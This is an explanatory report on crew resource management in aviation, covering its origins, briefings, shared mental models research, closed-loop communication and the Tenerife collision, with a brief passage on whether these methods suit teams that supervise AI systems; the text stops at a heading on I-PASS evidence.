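# Crew resource management in aviation and other hazardous industries, and its use for teams that supervise AI

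## What crew resource management is and why airlines adopted it

Crew resource management (CRM) is a set of training and procedures that teaches crews to work safely by using all the people, information and equipment available to them. It developed in airline cockpits around 1980, and the law now requires CRM training for pilots and cabin crew. The training covers skills other than handling the aircraft, such as how to share out the work when something breaks, or how a junior pilot should tell a captain that the aircraft is too low.

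NASA's *Airline Crew Training*, an account of the agency's part in the work, gives a definition that sorts the resources in crew resource management (CRM) into "hardware, software and liveware". Hardware is the aircraft's systems, software here means manuals, bulletins and charts, and liveware is people, including those not on board, such as air traffic controllers. The C in CRM originally stood for "cockpit" and had become "crew" by the mid-1980s. Later generations of the training also included flight attendants, dispatchers and mechanics.

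### Four terms

Non-technical skills are the social and thinking skills that CRM trains. *Whither CRM?* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers who include working airline captains, lists them as communication, leadership, teamwork, decision making, workload management and situation awareness. If an engine fails, shutting it down correctly is a technical skill, while dividing the work so that the first officer flies and the captain works out where to land is a non-technical one. A crew can shut the engine down perfectly and still fail to divide the work.

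The authority gradient is the difference in rank or perceived expertise between team members, which affects who speaks and who is heard. Even a slight gradient can keep a copilot from speaking up clearly. *Dyads and Triads at 35,000 Feet*, a 1984 paper by the NASA psychologist H. Clayton Foushee, reproduces a copilot's confidential report of one such case. Air traffic control had told the flight to level off at 21,000 feet. The copilot saw the captain climbing through that height and mentioned it, but too quietly for the captain to hear. The copilot then mentioned it again and pointed at the altimeter, and the captain, who had misread the instrument by 1,000 feet, went back down. The copilot called the captain approachable, wrote "I had no real reason to hold back", and blamed the delay on a bad habit that many copilots share. Foushee's explanation is that juniors who have flown with intimidating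 captains learn to keep quiet, and then do so even with captains who want them to speak up.

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Foushee describes a twin-engined jet that slid off the end of a runway after crossing the outer marker, a radio beacon on the approach path, about 60 knots too fast. The captain was apparently unaware of the speed. The evidence indicated that the first officer knew, but he made only a sheepish remark about a possible tailwind, so his awareness did not prevent the accident.

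A shared mental model is a team's common understanding of the task, the equipment and each member's role. In August 2013 an Airbus freighter crashed on approach to Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots. According to *80 Years of Aviation Safety* (Young, 2025), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pilots did not brief each other again after parts of the planned approach changed, and from then on they expected different things of the descent. The NTSB said the probable cause was that the crew continued an unstable approach and failed to monitor their altitude. It listed the captain's failure to tell the first officer what he intended among the contributing factors.

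### The accidents that better aircraft did not prevent

Few airline crews in the mid-twentieth century worked this way. Young quotes the pilot and author Ernest Gann, whose job as a copilot was partly to "keep the log, the flight plan, and my mouth shut". Flying was also far more dangerous then. In 1959 the United States had 40 fatal accidents per million departures, compared with close to zero today.

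Early efforts to improve on that focused largely on the machine and the individual pilot. Engineers and human factors specialists, who study how people and equipment fit together, refined each generation of aircraft so that it performed better and required less of the pilot. Airlines taught what Cliff Lawson, a training coordinator at United Airlines, called stick-and-rudder skills. Lawson told NASA that by the late 1970s the industry had begun to notice that the vast majority of accidents and incidents were happening in perfectly flyable aeroplanes. As a training coordinator, he had a stake in this claim, but it is consistent with Foushee's figure that about 65 percent of all accidents were still attributed to human error.

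The share of accidents that people cause goes up as engines and instruments fail less often, even if people get no worse. People changed their minds because they learned more about which errors crews were making. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Crew Resource Management* traces the whole development to flight recorders and cockpit voice recorders, which gave investigators new insight into why aircraft crashed. Voice recorders let investigators hear what the pilots had said to each other and notice what they hadn't said.

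A NASA review of jet transport accidents worldwide between 1968 and 1976 found more than 60 in which poor crew coordination played a significant part. Foushee, who reports the figure, does not give the total number of accidents, so the rate is unknown, but the figure does show that the problem was common. He explains that airlines put two or three people in a cockpit so that one would catch another's mistakes. This safeguard fails if the captain ignores a warning or if the person who has the information never passes it on, and adding a more skilled pilot fixes neither problem. Foushee cites a study which found that individual players' skills predicted 90 percent of a baseball team's effectiveness but only 35 percent of a basketball team's, because basketball depends more on how the players work together. He thought a cockpit crew in trouble needed the kind of teamwork that basketball requires.

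As early as 1971, Harper, Kidera and Cullen worked with a major airline on a simulator experiment in which captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated at a set point on the final approach in bad weather. In about a quarter of these flights, the simulated aircraft hit the ground because the first officer did not take over. This result is harder to dismiss than the incident reports, which were submitted voluntarily and so cannot show how often such failures happen.

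### Ruffell Smith's simulator study

*A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors* (H. P. Ruffell Smith, 1979) did more to shape CRM than any other study, though it was designed to measure how workload affects crews' errors, vigilance and decisions rather than crew management. It used full-mission simulation, in which a complete crew flies an entire trip in the simulator, with all the ordinary business of a flight. The scenario had two levels of workload. The researchers observed the crews and recorded heart rates and the basic behaviour of the aircraft.

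In the hard part of the scenario, as Foushee describes it, the crews flew a Boeing 747 from New York towards London. An oil-pressure problem forced them to shut down an engine, and they had to choose somewhere else to land because they could no longer reach London. While they were choosing, a hydraulic system failed. The weather was poor, air traffic control was less helpful than it might have been, and a member of the cabin crew kept asking the cockpit for help, always at a bad moment.

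On average, crews made more errors under the higher workload, but the number varied greatly from one crew to the next. The rise in errors was associated with vigilance times and the number of days since the last flight, but not with a rise in heart rate. If heart rate is a guide to strain, this counts against the idea that the worse crews were just under more strain. Crews also differed in how long they took to make decisions and the order in which they made them. Ruffell Smith thought these differences seemed related to how well the captain managed the resources on the flight deck.

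Foushee attributed most of the problems to poor coordination and few to a lack of technical knowledge. Some of the more serious errors happened when one crew member's demands interrupted another's task, and others when information arrived late or the captain led badly. The psychologist Robert Helmreich, who used the same data, identified several cases in which the captain made serious errors after taking over the flying while also trying to make the big decisions about the flight. He also pointed to an overloaded flight engineer, the third member of the crew, and to several crews in which juniors tried to take over the captain's responsibilities, so a domineering captain was not always the cause.

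Ruffell Smith did not design the study to test teamwork, and in his summary he went little further than "seemed related." He did not assign crews to good and bad managers, so a captain who managed well may also have been better at everything else. But he could compare qualified crews facing the same failures in the same order, and their results differed greatly. Accident reports can never provide that comparison. Foushee considered the simulators of the day realistic enough for such results to carry over almost completely to real flights. Helmreich expected results to be worse on real flights, where the danger is genuine.

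### The 1979 workshop and the first airline courses

Most histories date CRM from a 1979 NASA workshop called Resource Management on the Flightdeck, which brought airlines and government together. According to Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm's *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, research presented there traced the human error in most air crashes to failures of interpersonal communication, decision making and leadership. The examples included the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. The workshop also applied the label "cockpit resource management" to training meant to reduce pilot error by making better use of the people on the flight deck.

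Helmreich made the argument in his own paper at the workshop. Psychologists had mostly tested pilots one at a time, and mostly to screen out the disturbed. He reasoned that if they judge pilots alone in an emergency, the best will be those who are strongly goal-oriented, and sensitivity to other people will be only a bonus. But if many accidents come from a failure to work as a team, they should assess a whole crew under overload, and there he expected the best captains to be high in both traits. He also argued that because stress narrows attention and makes a crew rely more on its leader, the person making the decisions is the last one who should be overburdened with other tasks. CRM courses have kept this point ever since. His claim about captains was a hypothesis at the time, but Foushee reports that in a later study of airline pilots, both traits predicted how well crews coordinated.

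Many of the airlines at the workshop left committed to new training. United had particular reason to, because one of its crews had run out of fuel in 1978 while preoccupied with a minor fault. The NTSB had criticized the captain for not taking in what his juniors told him and the flight engineer for not pressing the point. In his workshop paper, *Flight manager and check-airman training*, United's J. E. Carroll (1980) argued for more effective training in resource management, above all for managers and check airmen, the senior pilots who examine other pilots.

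United launched its programme in 1981. Helmreich and colleagues call it the first comprehensive one in the United States, though others had begun similar training earlier. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (1995), the US military was running team training for flight crews in the 1950s, and Pan American began "crew concept training" in the 1970s after a series of accidents in the Pacific. KLM in the Netherlands had a human factors course by the end of that decade. Sellards, in *Cockpit Resource Management at USAir*, dates his airline's programme to 1979.

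Consultants who had trained corporate managers helped write the United course. It closely followed the Managerial Grid, a method by the psychologists Robert Blake and Jane Mouton, who held that the best managers attend to both the task and the people doing it. Pilots diagnosed their own management styles in an intensive seminar. Courses of this kind soon included an annual refresher, and some airlines added full simulator flights, where crews could practise without risk to their licences.

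Some pilots denounced the early courses as "charm school" or as an attempt to tamper with their personalities. Their criticism of the content had some merit, because many courses taught general principles of getting along without defining what a pilot should do in a cockpit. One popular exercise had crews rank supplies for survival on the Moon. Still, accidents kept up the pressure for better training. After an airliner struck a bridge and crashed into the Potomac River, the NTSB in 1982 recommended that pilot training cover resource management and assertiveness.

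### Beyond the cockpit

Other industries where small teams do dangerous work adopted the method, usually under their own names. Shipping had bridge resource management by 1993 and later renamed it maritime resource management. Railways have rail resource management, and hospitals and offshore oil platforms have also adapted the training. This report uses "safety resource management" as a collective label for all such programmes outside aviation.

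The same skills may be useful to a newer kind of team, the AI supervision team, whose members watch, approve, correct or stop AI systems in operation. Examples include control-room staff who help a driverless taxi when it cannot find a way past an obstruction, software engineers who approve or refuse the commands that an AI coding agent proposes to run, and security analysts who review what an automated monitor has flagged and can shut an agent down. Helmreich had a related worry in 1979, when he suspected that the growing automation of aircraft might weaken a crew's sense of personal responsibility. He quoted a senior captain who said that pilots sometimes joked that the janitor could fly the plane as well as they did.

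It is an open question how much of CRM carries over to such work. CRM was developed among people who sit within arm's reach of each other, hold licences for the same machine and look at much the same instruments. People who supervise AI systems may each be watching several at once, in different buildings, with nothing to do until one goes wrong. An AI system that joins a crew as a working member has no rank to defer to and no career to protect, and it is unclear whether it can take part in a briefing or a challenge in any sense that a pilot would recognise. Some CRM procedures may work unchanged in these settings, while others may depend on something that only a human crew has. How much carries over could well differ between a team that works alongside an AI system and a team that only oversees one.

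## Briefing a team so that its members share one picture of the work

Two airline pilots who have never met can quickly operate an aircraft as a team because both have trained on the same standard operating procedures, the airline's fixed sequences of actions, checklists and spoken callouts. These procedures cover what is common to every flight, so the crew also holds a briefing, a short discussion before the work begins, to agree on what is different about that day's flight.

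### What a briefing covers

A thorough briefing has six parts. Suppose a captain is leading a briefing with a first officer before they descend towards an airport with thunderstorms nearby.

1. The goal. The captain wants to land at the planned airport, but tells the first officer that landing late or somewhere else is acceptable.
2. The plan. They go through the route, the runway, and the heights and speeds they expect to see on the way down.
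3. The roles. The first officer will fly. The captain will watch the instruments and talk to air traffic control.
4. The expected threats. The captain names the storms, and the first officer mentions being new to this type of aircraft. They agree to ask for a route around the storms and to take the checklists slowly.
5. The conditions for stopping or changing the plan. If the aircraft is too fast or out of line with the runway at 1,000 feet, they will go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. After two failed attempts they will fly to another airport.
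6. An invitation to speak. The captain asks what the plan has missed, and waits for an answer.

The fourth part, naming threats, can help even when both pilots can see the weather. Shively, Lachter and colleagues (2018), in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, a NASA paper on extending CRM to automated systems, explain that naming a threat aloud makes all crew members more likely to deal with it consciously and lets them agree on how to avoid it while they still have time. They also count threats inside the team, such as an inexperienced member.

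The leader also uses the briefing to establish how the team will work together. The Flight Safety Foundation recommends a preflight briefing that includes the cabin crew, and wants captains to encourage the first officer to voice any concern about the flight. Encouragement doesn't guarantee that the first officer will speak up. In Foushee's example, the copilot hesitated to correct an altitude error even though the captain was approachable.

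A crew should brief again whenever the conditions or the goal change, for instance when air traffic control assigns a different runway. The pilots of the freighter that crashed at Birmingham did not brief again. A second briefing can be much shorter than the first because it only has to cover what has changed and how that affects roles and limits. Roles often change when something breaks. Shively and colleagues describe how a captain may then give the first officer both the flying and the radio, to leave someone free to run a checklist and work on a new destination. The pilot who is flying normally leaves the radio to the other pilot, so both need to know about the switch.

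After the flight, the crew holds a debriefing to compare the plan with what happened and to discuss where their expectations differed and what they would do differently. A briefing can align the members' expectations, but they can't know whether those expectations were right until the work is done. Shively and colleagues expect debriefing to help individuals, teams that are likely to work together again, and the organisation as a whole. Airline pilots may not fly together again for months, so much of the benefit depends on each pilot remembering the lesson or on someone passing it to the airline. Instructors also use debriefing for training after simulator sessions.

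### Why a shared picture should help

The usual explanation of why briefings work is the theory of shared mental models, which Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed in 1990. A mental model is a person's organised knowledge of how something works, which they use to explain what is happening and predict what will happen next. Cannon-Bowers and Salas had noticed that expert teams "can often coordinate their behavior without the need to communicate", and thought matching mental models might be the reason.

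In the 1993 version of the theory, which Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, summarise, an effective team shares four models:

- The equipment model is an understanding of the technology, such as what the autopilot will do in each of its modes.
- The task model covers procedures, strategies and conditions, such as how a storm near the runway affects a landing.
- The team interaction model covers who is responsible for what and how the members work together.
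- The team model covers the members themselves, including their knowledge, strengths and weaknesses.

Pilots develop their mental model of the equipment mostly through training. A briefing adds more to the other three models because it covers the plan, the roles and any relevant facts about the people, such as the first officer's inexperience.

If two people understand a situation the same way and know each other's jobs, each can predict what the other will do and need, and can prepare for it without being asked. Researchers call this implicit coordination. Bisbey and colleagues, writing in the *Journal of Expertise*, give the example of a surgical team whose nurses and physicians anticipate each other's needs and know whom to look to when a problem arises. Team members whose understandings differ or are wrong may miss the signs of a problem or skip steps in a procedure. In theory, shared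 understanding helps most in urgent situations, when nobody has time to explain.

Members of a team can know different things as long as each knows who knows what. A surgeon, for example, can manage without an anaesthetist's expertise if the surgeon knows who has it. Psychologists call this arrangement transactive memory, and they use "team cognition" as a general term for both transactive memory and shared mental models.

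### Measuring agreement, and whether the team is right

Researchers most often measure how similar two people's mental models are by having each person separately rate how closely parts of the task are related, then comparing the ratings. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* describes a typical version, in which students about to fly a combat simulation together rated every pair among eight concepts, such as "find the enemy" and "protect your teammate", from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related).

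Here is a smaller, invented example with four concepts from a landing, which make six pairs. An experienced instructor has rated the same pairs.

| Pair of concepts | Captain | First officer | Instructor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and weather | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Speed and fuel | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Speed and going around | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Weather and fuel | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Weather and going around | 6 | 5 | 6 |
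| Fuel and going around | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The similarity score is the correlation between the two pilots' columns, which is 1 if their ratings rise and fall together perfectly and around 0 if the ratings are unrelated. To calculate it, we subtract each pilot's average rating, which is 4 for both, from every rating. We then multiply the captain's result by the first officer's in each row and add up the products, which gives 5. Finally, we divide 5 by the square root of 28 × 14, where 28 and 14 are the two pilots' sums of squared differences from 4, and get 0.25.

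Nearly all of the disagreement is in the last row. The first officer knows that each failed attempt to land burns fuel that the crew may need to reach another airport, while the captain treats the two as unrelated. If the first officer had shared the captain's view and answered 1 instead of 6, the similarity score would rise to 0.98, but the crew would be worse off because neither pilot would connect failed landings with fuel. The first officer's accuracy, meaning the correlation with the instructor's ratings, would drop from 0.95 to 0.29.

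Mathieu and colleagues wrote in 2000 that "similarity does not equal quality". A team that shares a mistaken idea of its priorities may work together smoothly towards the wrong goal, and the lack of friction gives its members no reason to suspect a mistake.

Some researchers turn each person's ratings into a network before comparing them. Pathfinder, the program that Lim and Klein used, keeps a direct link between two concepts only if no route through other concepts is shorter. In their example, the distance from A to B is 1, from B to C is 3 and from A to C is 5. The program drops the link from A to C because the route through B is only 4. The similarity of two people's networks is the number of links that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If one network has four links and the other has three of the same ones, the score is 3/4, or 0.75.

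Correlations and Pathfinder scores mostly agree when researchers apply them to the same ratings, but the choice of question makes much more difference. In *Evaluating shared mental model measures*, 96 pairs of students rated how related the concepts were, put the same concepts in order, and judged how far each one caused another to increase or decrease. If the three methods measured the same thing, a pair that scored as similar on one should have scored as similar on the others. The strongest correlation between any two of the measures was only 0.26 in size. A finding about "shared mental models" may depend on which questions the students were asked.

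### Evidence that it helps

Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues tested the theory in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000) with 56 pairs of undergraduates, who flew a series of missions in a PC flight-combat simulation. The researchers reduced the four models to two, one about the task and one about the team, and measured both with paired ratings that each student completed alone. Pairs whose models of either kind were more similar went on to work together better and perform better. Team process, meaning coordination, cooperation and communication, fully accounted for the link with performance, so thinking alike did not help pairs who coordinated no better. Lim and Klein accordingly report that the experiment showed no significant direct relationship between similarity and performance.

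*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 65 studies covering 3,738 teams and corrected the correlations for unreliable measurement. Team cognition had a correlation of 0.38 with performance, which corresponds to about 14 percent of the variation in performance between teams, and a correlation of 0.43 with team process. For shared mental models in particular, similarity had a correlation of 0.30 with performance and accuracy had one of 0.34, so the data give no strong reason to prioritize one over the other.

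These averages probably make the theory look slightly stronger than it is. The correlation was 0.44 when people rated a team's performance, but 0.31 for objective measures such as the number of targets destroyed. The paper suggests that raters may give a better score to a team that seems to think alike. The differences between types of team are harder to reconcile with the theory. The correlation with performance was lowest, at 0.25, in action teams, whose members coordinate physical tasks against the clock, as a cockpit crew does. It was 0.40 in decision-making teams and 0.52 in project teams. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had predicted that similar and accurate models would matter most in action teams. However, the link between a team's models and how well its members worked together was closer in action teams than in decision-making teams.

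The early meta-analysis also found that transactive memory predicted performance better than similar or accurate mental models did. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017), in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork: a continuation*, added newer studies and found that the mental models predicted performance better, though transactive memory was still more closely related to team process.

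Studies of real teams are rarer, and their results conflict. Lim and Klein followed 71 newly formed combat teams in the Singapore Army. Ten weeks after the teams formed, the soldiers rated pairs of statements about their tasks and teamwork, and three experienced captains provided expert ratings for comparison. Three weeks later, assessors scored each team on six jungle exercises, such as laying an ambush and evacuating the injured. For task models, similarity between teammates correlated with performance at 0.29 and accuracy at 0.42. For teamwork models, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.23. Lim and Klein had expected agreement to help more when the team was also right, but they found no sign of this. The average similarity score was only 0.20, although the soldiers trained together and spent most of their time together, so members of even a good team may have pictures of the work that are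 far from identical.

Smith-Jentsch, Mathieu and Kraiger (2005), in *Investigating linear and interactive effects of shared mental models*, compared the mental models of 306 air traffic controllers with the safety and efficiency records of 47 airports. Neither of the two kinds of model they measured was, on its own, significantly related to either record. Only the combination of the two predicted the outcomes, a much weaker result than one would expect from the theory.

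Nearly all of this evidence is correlational, so similar mental models may be a result of good teamwork rather than a cause of it. *Performance implications of leader briefings and team-interaction training for team adaptation* (Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu, 2000) describes the experiment that gives the best evidence that briefings make a difference. The researchers put 237 undergraduates into 79 three-person tank crews in a simple simulation, and varied the leaders' briefings, the training in how to work together, and whether the environment was familiar or new. Both the briefings and the training affected the members' mental models, which in turn improved communication and performance. Models and communication mattered more in the new environment. Students in a simple tank game differ greatly from airline crews, but because the researchers controlled the briefings, their experiment supports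 causal claims better than the correlational studies do.

Briefings may also help some teams more than others. Niler and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, conclude from another meta-analysis that team cognition matters most when a team gets little other support from its composition, leadership, structure or technology. Strong procedures and long training may provide some of that support for an airline crew. An improvised team with neither probably has more to gain from a good briefing.

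### The objection that coordination is something a team does

Nancy Cooke and colleagues, who developed the theory of interactive team cognition, think the research described so far measures the wrong thing. *Team Cognition as Interaction* argues that a team's thinking is an activity that takes place between its members in a particular setting, and that researchers have to measure it at the level of the whole team. Questionnaires that each member fills in alone capture what individuals know, but not whether anyone passes a fact on in time or whether the others act on it.

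Accident reports lend this objection some support. When the twin-engined jet that Foushee describes ran off the end of the runway, the first officer apparently knew that it was going much too fast, so he would have done well on a test of knowledge. The flight-combat experiment also fits Cooke's view, because similar mental models helped only when they led to better interaction.

Supporters of shared mental models can accept that interaction matters and still hold that knowledge shapes it. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus quote an earlier review by Kozlowski and Ilgen: "Process begets structure, which in turn guides process". As people work together they form common expectations, which affect how they work together next time. In the same meta-analysis, team process and cohesion together explained 11.6 percent of the variation in performance, and adding team cognition raised this to 18.4 percent.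 The extra 6.8 points might still reflect interaction that the original researchers measured badly, so this evidence is suggestive at best. The tank experiment is better support, because changing what leaders told their crews beforehand affected the crews' models and, through them, their communication.

For someone who runs briefings, the two theories differ mainly in how to tell whether a briefing has worked. A supporter of shared mental models would question the members separately afterwards and compare their answers. Cooke's theory implies that the briefer should watch how the members handle the first surprise. Questioning them is quicker and can reveal a misunderstanding before it does harm, but only watching will reveal a member who understands the briefing and still stays silent when the surprise comes.

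### How briefings fail

A captain who has given the same briefing hundreds of times can recite it while both pilots think about something else. Much of it repeats standard procedures the crew already knows, so the one unusual item of the day is easy to miss. In the tank experiment, shared models mattered most when the situation was new, which suggests that it makes more sense to begin with whatever is different about this flight and leave the routine to the procedures. Shively and colleagues suggest drawing in a member who responds very little by stating an intention and having that person verify it.

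A briefing in which only the leader speaks can make a team worse. If the leader is mistaken, the briefing spreads the mistake, as it would if the captain in the worked example persuaded the first officer that fuel had nothing to do with going around. It also leaves out anything that only the other members know. *Teamwork doesn't just happen* (Grote and Kozlowski, 2023) summarises research in which sharing information, including what only one member knows, has a correlation of 0.42 with team performance. A question such as "What would make you want to abandon this landing?" requires the first officer to think about the plan and say something about it, whereas "Any questions?" at the end of a long speech is easy to answer with a shake of the head.

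Other briefings describe the plan well but leave out what would make the crew abandon it. Under the heading of assertiveness, the Flight Safety Foundation warns about incidents and accidents in which the crew had not briefed an option such as going around. If the crew has agreed on a speed limit for the approach, a first officer who wants to abandon the landing only has to read out the speed, rather than dispute the captain's judgement close to the ground with only seconds to decide. The limit has to be specific, because if the captain says "we'll go around if it doesn't look right", the two pilots still have to work out at 500 feet what "right" means.

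## Passing on information and confirming that it was understood

A briefing sets a crew's expectations, but new information keeps arriving afterwards, and it usually reaches one person first. A controller changes an aircraft's altitude, or a nurse notices that a patient is breathing faster, and someone else needs to know. Shively and colleagues describe a simple model that CRM courses may teach, in which one person sends a message and another receives it and gives feedback. Until the feedback comes, the crew should assume that no communication has taken place, however clearly the first person spoke.

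### Closed-loop communication

Closed-loop communication turns that model into a routine:

1. The sender addresses a particular person and gives the message.
2. The receiver repeats the parts that matter, such as a height or a dose. Pilots call this the readback.
3. The sender compares the readback with the original message, then confirms or corrects it. After a correction, the receiver reads the message back again.

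Suppose a controller wants Flight 214 to descend to 11,000 feet because another aircraft is crossing below it at 10,000. The controller tells Flight 214 to descend to "one one thousand", and the pilot repeats "one one thousand" with the flight number. The controller hears the correct altitude and moves on to the next aircraft. The exchange takes a few seconds.

Now suppose the pilot usually gets 10,000 feet on this route, expects it again, and reads back "one zero thousand". The controller could correct the mistake in a few words, but is planning the next call and doesn't notice it. Because controllers often let a correct readback pass without comment, the pilot takes the silence as confirmation and descends to the other aircraft's altitude. The readback may even have done some harm by making the pilot surer of the wrong number.

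Kim Cardosi analysed recordings of American air traffic control in the 1990s and found that pilots made mistakes in fewer than one in a hundred readbacks of controllers' instructions, though controllers missed some of them. These mistakes are hard to catch partly because they are rare. A controller who has just heard a hundred correct readbacks has little reason to listen closely to the next one.

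Outside radio communication, the first step fails more often than one might expect. If a surgeon says "someone call the blood bank", everyone in the room can assume that somebody else is doing it. If no feedback comes, the sender has to try another way. Shively and colleagues expect a crew member with important information to keep trying different methods until it clearly gets through, as the copilot Foushee describes did when he pointed at the altimeter.

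### Standard phraseology

Readbacks catch more errors when each word has only one meaning. Pilots and controllers therefore use standard phraseology, a fixed vocabulary for routine messages. They say most numbers digit by digit, such as "one five" instead of "fifteen", which is easily misheard as "fifty". "Roger" means only that the speaker has received the whole message. A pilot who also intends to obey it says "wilco", and one answering a yes-or-no question says "affirm" or "negative".

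A fixed vocabulary covers only the situations its designers foresaw, so crews need plain language for the rest. The risk of misunderstanding is greatest when a speaker makes up a phrase that sounds standard, because listeners will fill in the meaning they expect.

### Verbalize, verify, monitor

Teams can use closed-loop communication to check a message and "verbalize, verify, monitor" to check an action before anyone takes it. Shively and colleagues describe the second method as a CRM tool for catching errors. The person about to act first says what they intend to do. A colleague checks that it fits the team's goal, and both then watch whether the action has the intended result.

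Pilots taxiing at an unfamiliar airport can check with each other at every junction. Well before the turn, the pilot who is steering says "I intend to turn right", or asks "Is the next turn to the right?" if unsure. The other pilot looks at the chart and confirms the turn, and both watch where the aircraft goes. If they are busy, the other pilot can nod instead of speaking, as long as the pilot who is steering sees it.

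The order matters because if the pilot announces the turn while already making it, the colleague can only object to a turn that is under way. Young describes a version for automated systems called CAMI (confirm, activate, monitor, intervene), in which the last step is a reminder to step in if the system does something the crew did not intend.

### The Tenerife collision

On 27 March 1977 a bomb exploded in the terminal at Las Palmas airport on Gran Canaria, and the airport closed. Many of its flights diverted to Los Rodeos airport on the neighbouring island of Tenerife, including two Boeing 747s, KLM 4805 from Amsterdam and Pan Am 1736 from Los Angeles. Parked aircraft blocked the taxiway, so when Las Palmas reopened, both 747s had to taxi along the runway. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121* and NOVA's *The Final Eight Minutes* reproduce the cockpit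 recordings from the Spanish investigation, with times to a fraction of a second.

KLM taxied first to the far end of the runway, where it would turn round and take off in the opposite direction. The controller told Pan Am to follow and to leave by the third exit on the left. The Pan Am captain thought he had heard "first", so the crew asked again, and the controller replied, "one, two, three, third, third one". The crew still missed the exit. According to NOVA, the third exit would have required a turn of roughly 135 degrees, and the fourth was much easier. By this time low cloud had drifted across the airport, and the tower could see neither aircraft.

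A crew in KLM's position needs two separate permissions. The air traffic control (ATC) clearance gives the route to fly after departure, and the take-off clearance allows the aircraft to start its take-off run. According to the flight recorder data in *B742 / B741, Tenerife Canary Islands Spain, 1977*, KLM's engine power rose slightly once the aircraft had turned round. The first officer said, "Wait a minute, we don't have an ATC clearance." The captain answered that he knew, and told him to ask for it. The first officer radioed that KLM was ready for take-off and was waiting for its ATC clearance. The controller's reply included the words "you are cleared" and "right turn after takeoff", but it gave only the route, not permission to take off.

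The first officer read the route back correctly. Less than two seconds into the readback, the captain released the brakes and then said, "Let's go." The first officer ended the readback with "we're now at takeoff". The controller apparently took this to mean that KLM was in position and waiting. He said "Okay", and about two seconds later, "Stand by for takeoff ... I will call you."

The Pan Am crew also did not take the phrase as a clear sign that KLM was moving, but they wanted to make their own position plain. While the controller was telling KLM to stand by, they radioed that they were "still taxiing down the runway". The two transmissions interfered with each other because they were on the same frequency, and the KLM crew heard a shrill noise for three or four seconds. Spanish investigators judged the controller's instruction less clear than it should have been but still intelligible.

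The next exchange was clearly audible. The controller asked Pan Am to report when it was off the runway, and Pan Am replied, "Okay, we'll report when we're clear." In the KLM cockpit, the flight engineer asked, "Is he not clear, then?" The captain didn't catch the question, so the engineer asked again, "Is he not clear, that Pan American?" The captain answered with an emphatic "Oh, yes." Neither of the other crew members in the cockpit objected again. About 13 seconds later, the KLM aircraft struck the Pan Am aircraft. The collision killed all 248 people on the KLM flight and 335 on the Pan Am flight, where 61 survived.

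### What better wording could and could not have prevented

Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation (1978), in *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash*, named the KLM captain's actions as the fundamental cause. He took off without clearance, did not obey the instruction to stand by, did not stop when Pan Am reported that it was still on the runway, and confidently gave the engineer a wrong answer. The report listed "inadequate language" only as a contributing factor. The Aviation Safety Network, which keeps a database of accidents, is less critical of the captain and concludes that both sides used their usual terminology and misunderstood each other. The Dutch authorities, who published their own comments on the investigation, took a similar position.

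There is a good case that the wording misled the controller. When the Spanish, American and Dutch teams first listened to the tower recording together, hardly anyone understood "we're now at takeoff" to mean that the aircraft was taking off, even though they, unlike the controller, knew what happened next. If the first officer had said "we are taking off", the controller could have ordered KLM to stop about seven seconds after it began to move.

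The investigators recommended concise, unequivocal language. They also recommended that controllers leave the word "take-off" out of the route clearance and issue it some time apart from the take-off clearance. According to *Runway Incursion .... Tenerife 40th Anniversary*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, controllers now use "take-off" only in the take-off clearance, and tell a crew that has to wait on the runway to "line up and wait".

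Closed-loop communication might also have helped. KLM never acknowledged the instruction to stand by, and the controller's next call, about five seconds later, was to Pan Am. A controller who treated the missing readback as a failed message would have called KLM again, about 20 seconds before the impact. But no choice of words could have stopped the two transmissions from overlapping. The same mailing-list discussion mentions a device called Contran that was meant to prevent this. Some control units used it, but airlines opposed it because of the cost, and regulators never required it.

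The captain's decision is much harder to explain by vocabulary. Half a minute before he released the brakes, he had agreed that they had no ATC clearance, yet he started the take-off as soon as he heard the route. The Spanish investigators thought he was growing tense because the weather was worsening and strict new Dutch limits on working hours might force him to cancel the flight. He announced the take-off about a second after releasing the brakes, so his colleagues had no announcement to check before it began.

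The engineer's question was clear enough, and the captain heard it the second time and replied. This closed the loop, but the answer was false, and the captain could not see through the cloud whether the runway was empty. Closing the loop confirms that a message was received but does not guarantee that it is true. The engineer would have had to reject the answer and press a senior captain to stop, and the investigators suspected that the captain's great prestige discouraged this.

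### Handover between shifts

In a handover, someone going off duty briefs their replacement on what has happened so far. The person leaving may soon be asleep, so anything they forget to mention can be hard to recover. The handover also transfers responsibility. Pilots transfer control of the aircraft with a short exchange in which one says "you have control" and the other answers "I have control", so that they never both think the other is flying. A doctor who hands over 15 patients at the end of a night shift needs a longer procedure.

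I-PASS is a format for such handovers whose name lists its five parts. Here is how a doctor might use it for an invented patient, a child with asthma:

- Illness severity: "She's the one I'm most worried about tonight."
- Patient summary: she arrived this morning, needed oxygen, and has improved slowly on her medication.
- Action list: examine her at ten o'clock and look at the blood test that is due at midnight.
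- Situation awareness and contingency plans: if she needs more oxygen than she does now, call the intensive care team straight away.
- Synthesis by receiver: the incoming doctor restates the main points, asks questions, and says what needs doing.

The fourth part resembles the section of a cockpit briefing that sets out the conditions for changing the plan. The fifth is a readback in which the incoming doctor restates the case in their own words, which makes it harder to repeat something without understanding it.

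### The evidence for I-PASS

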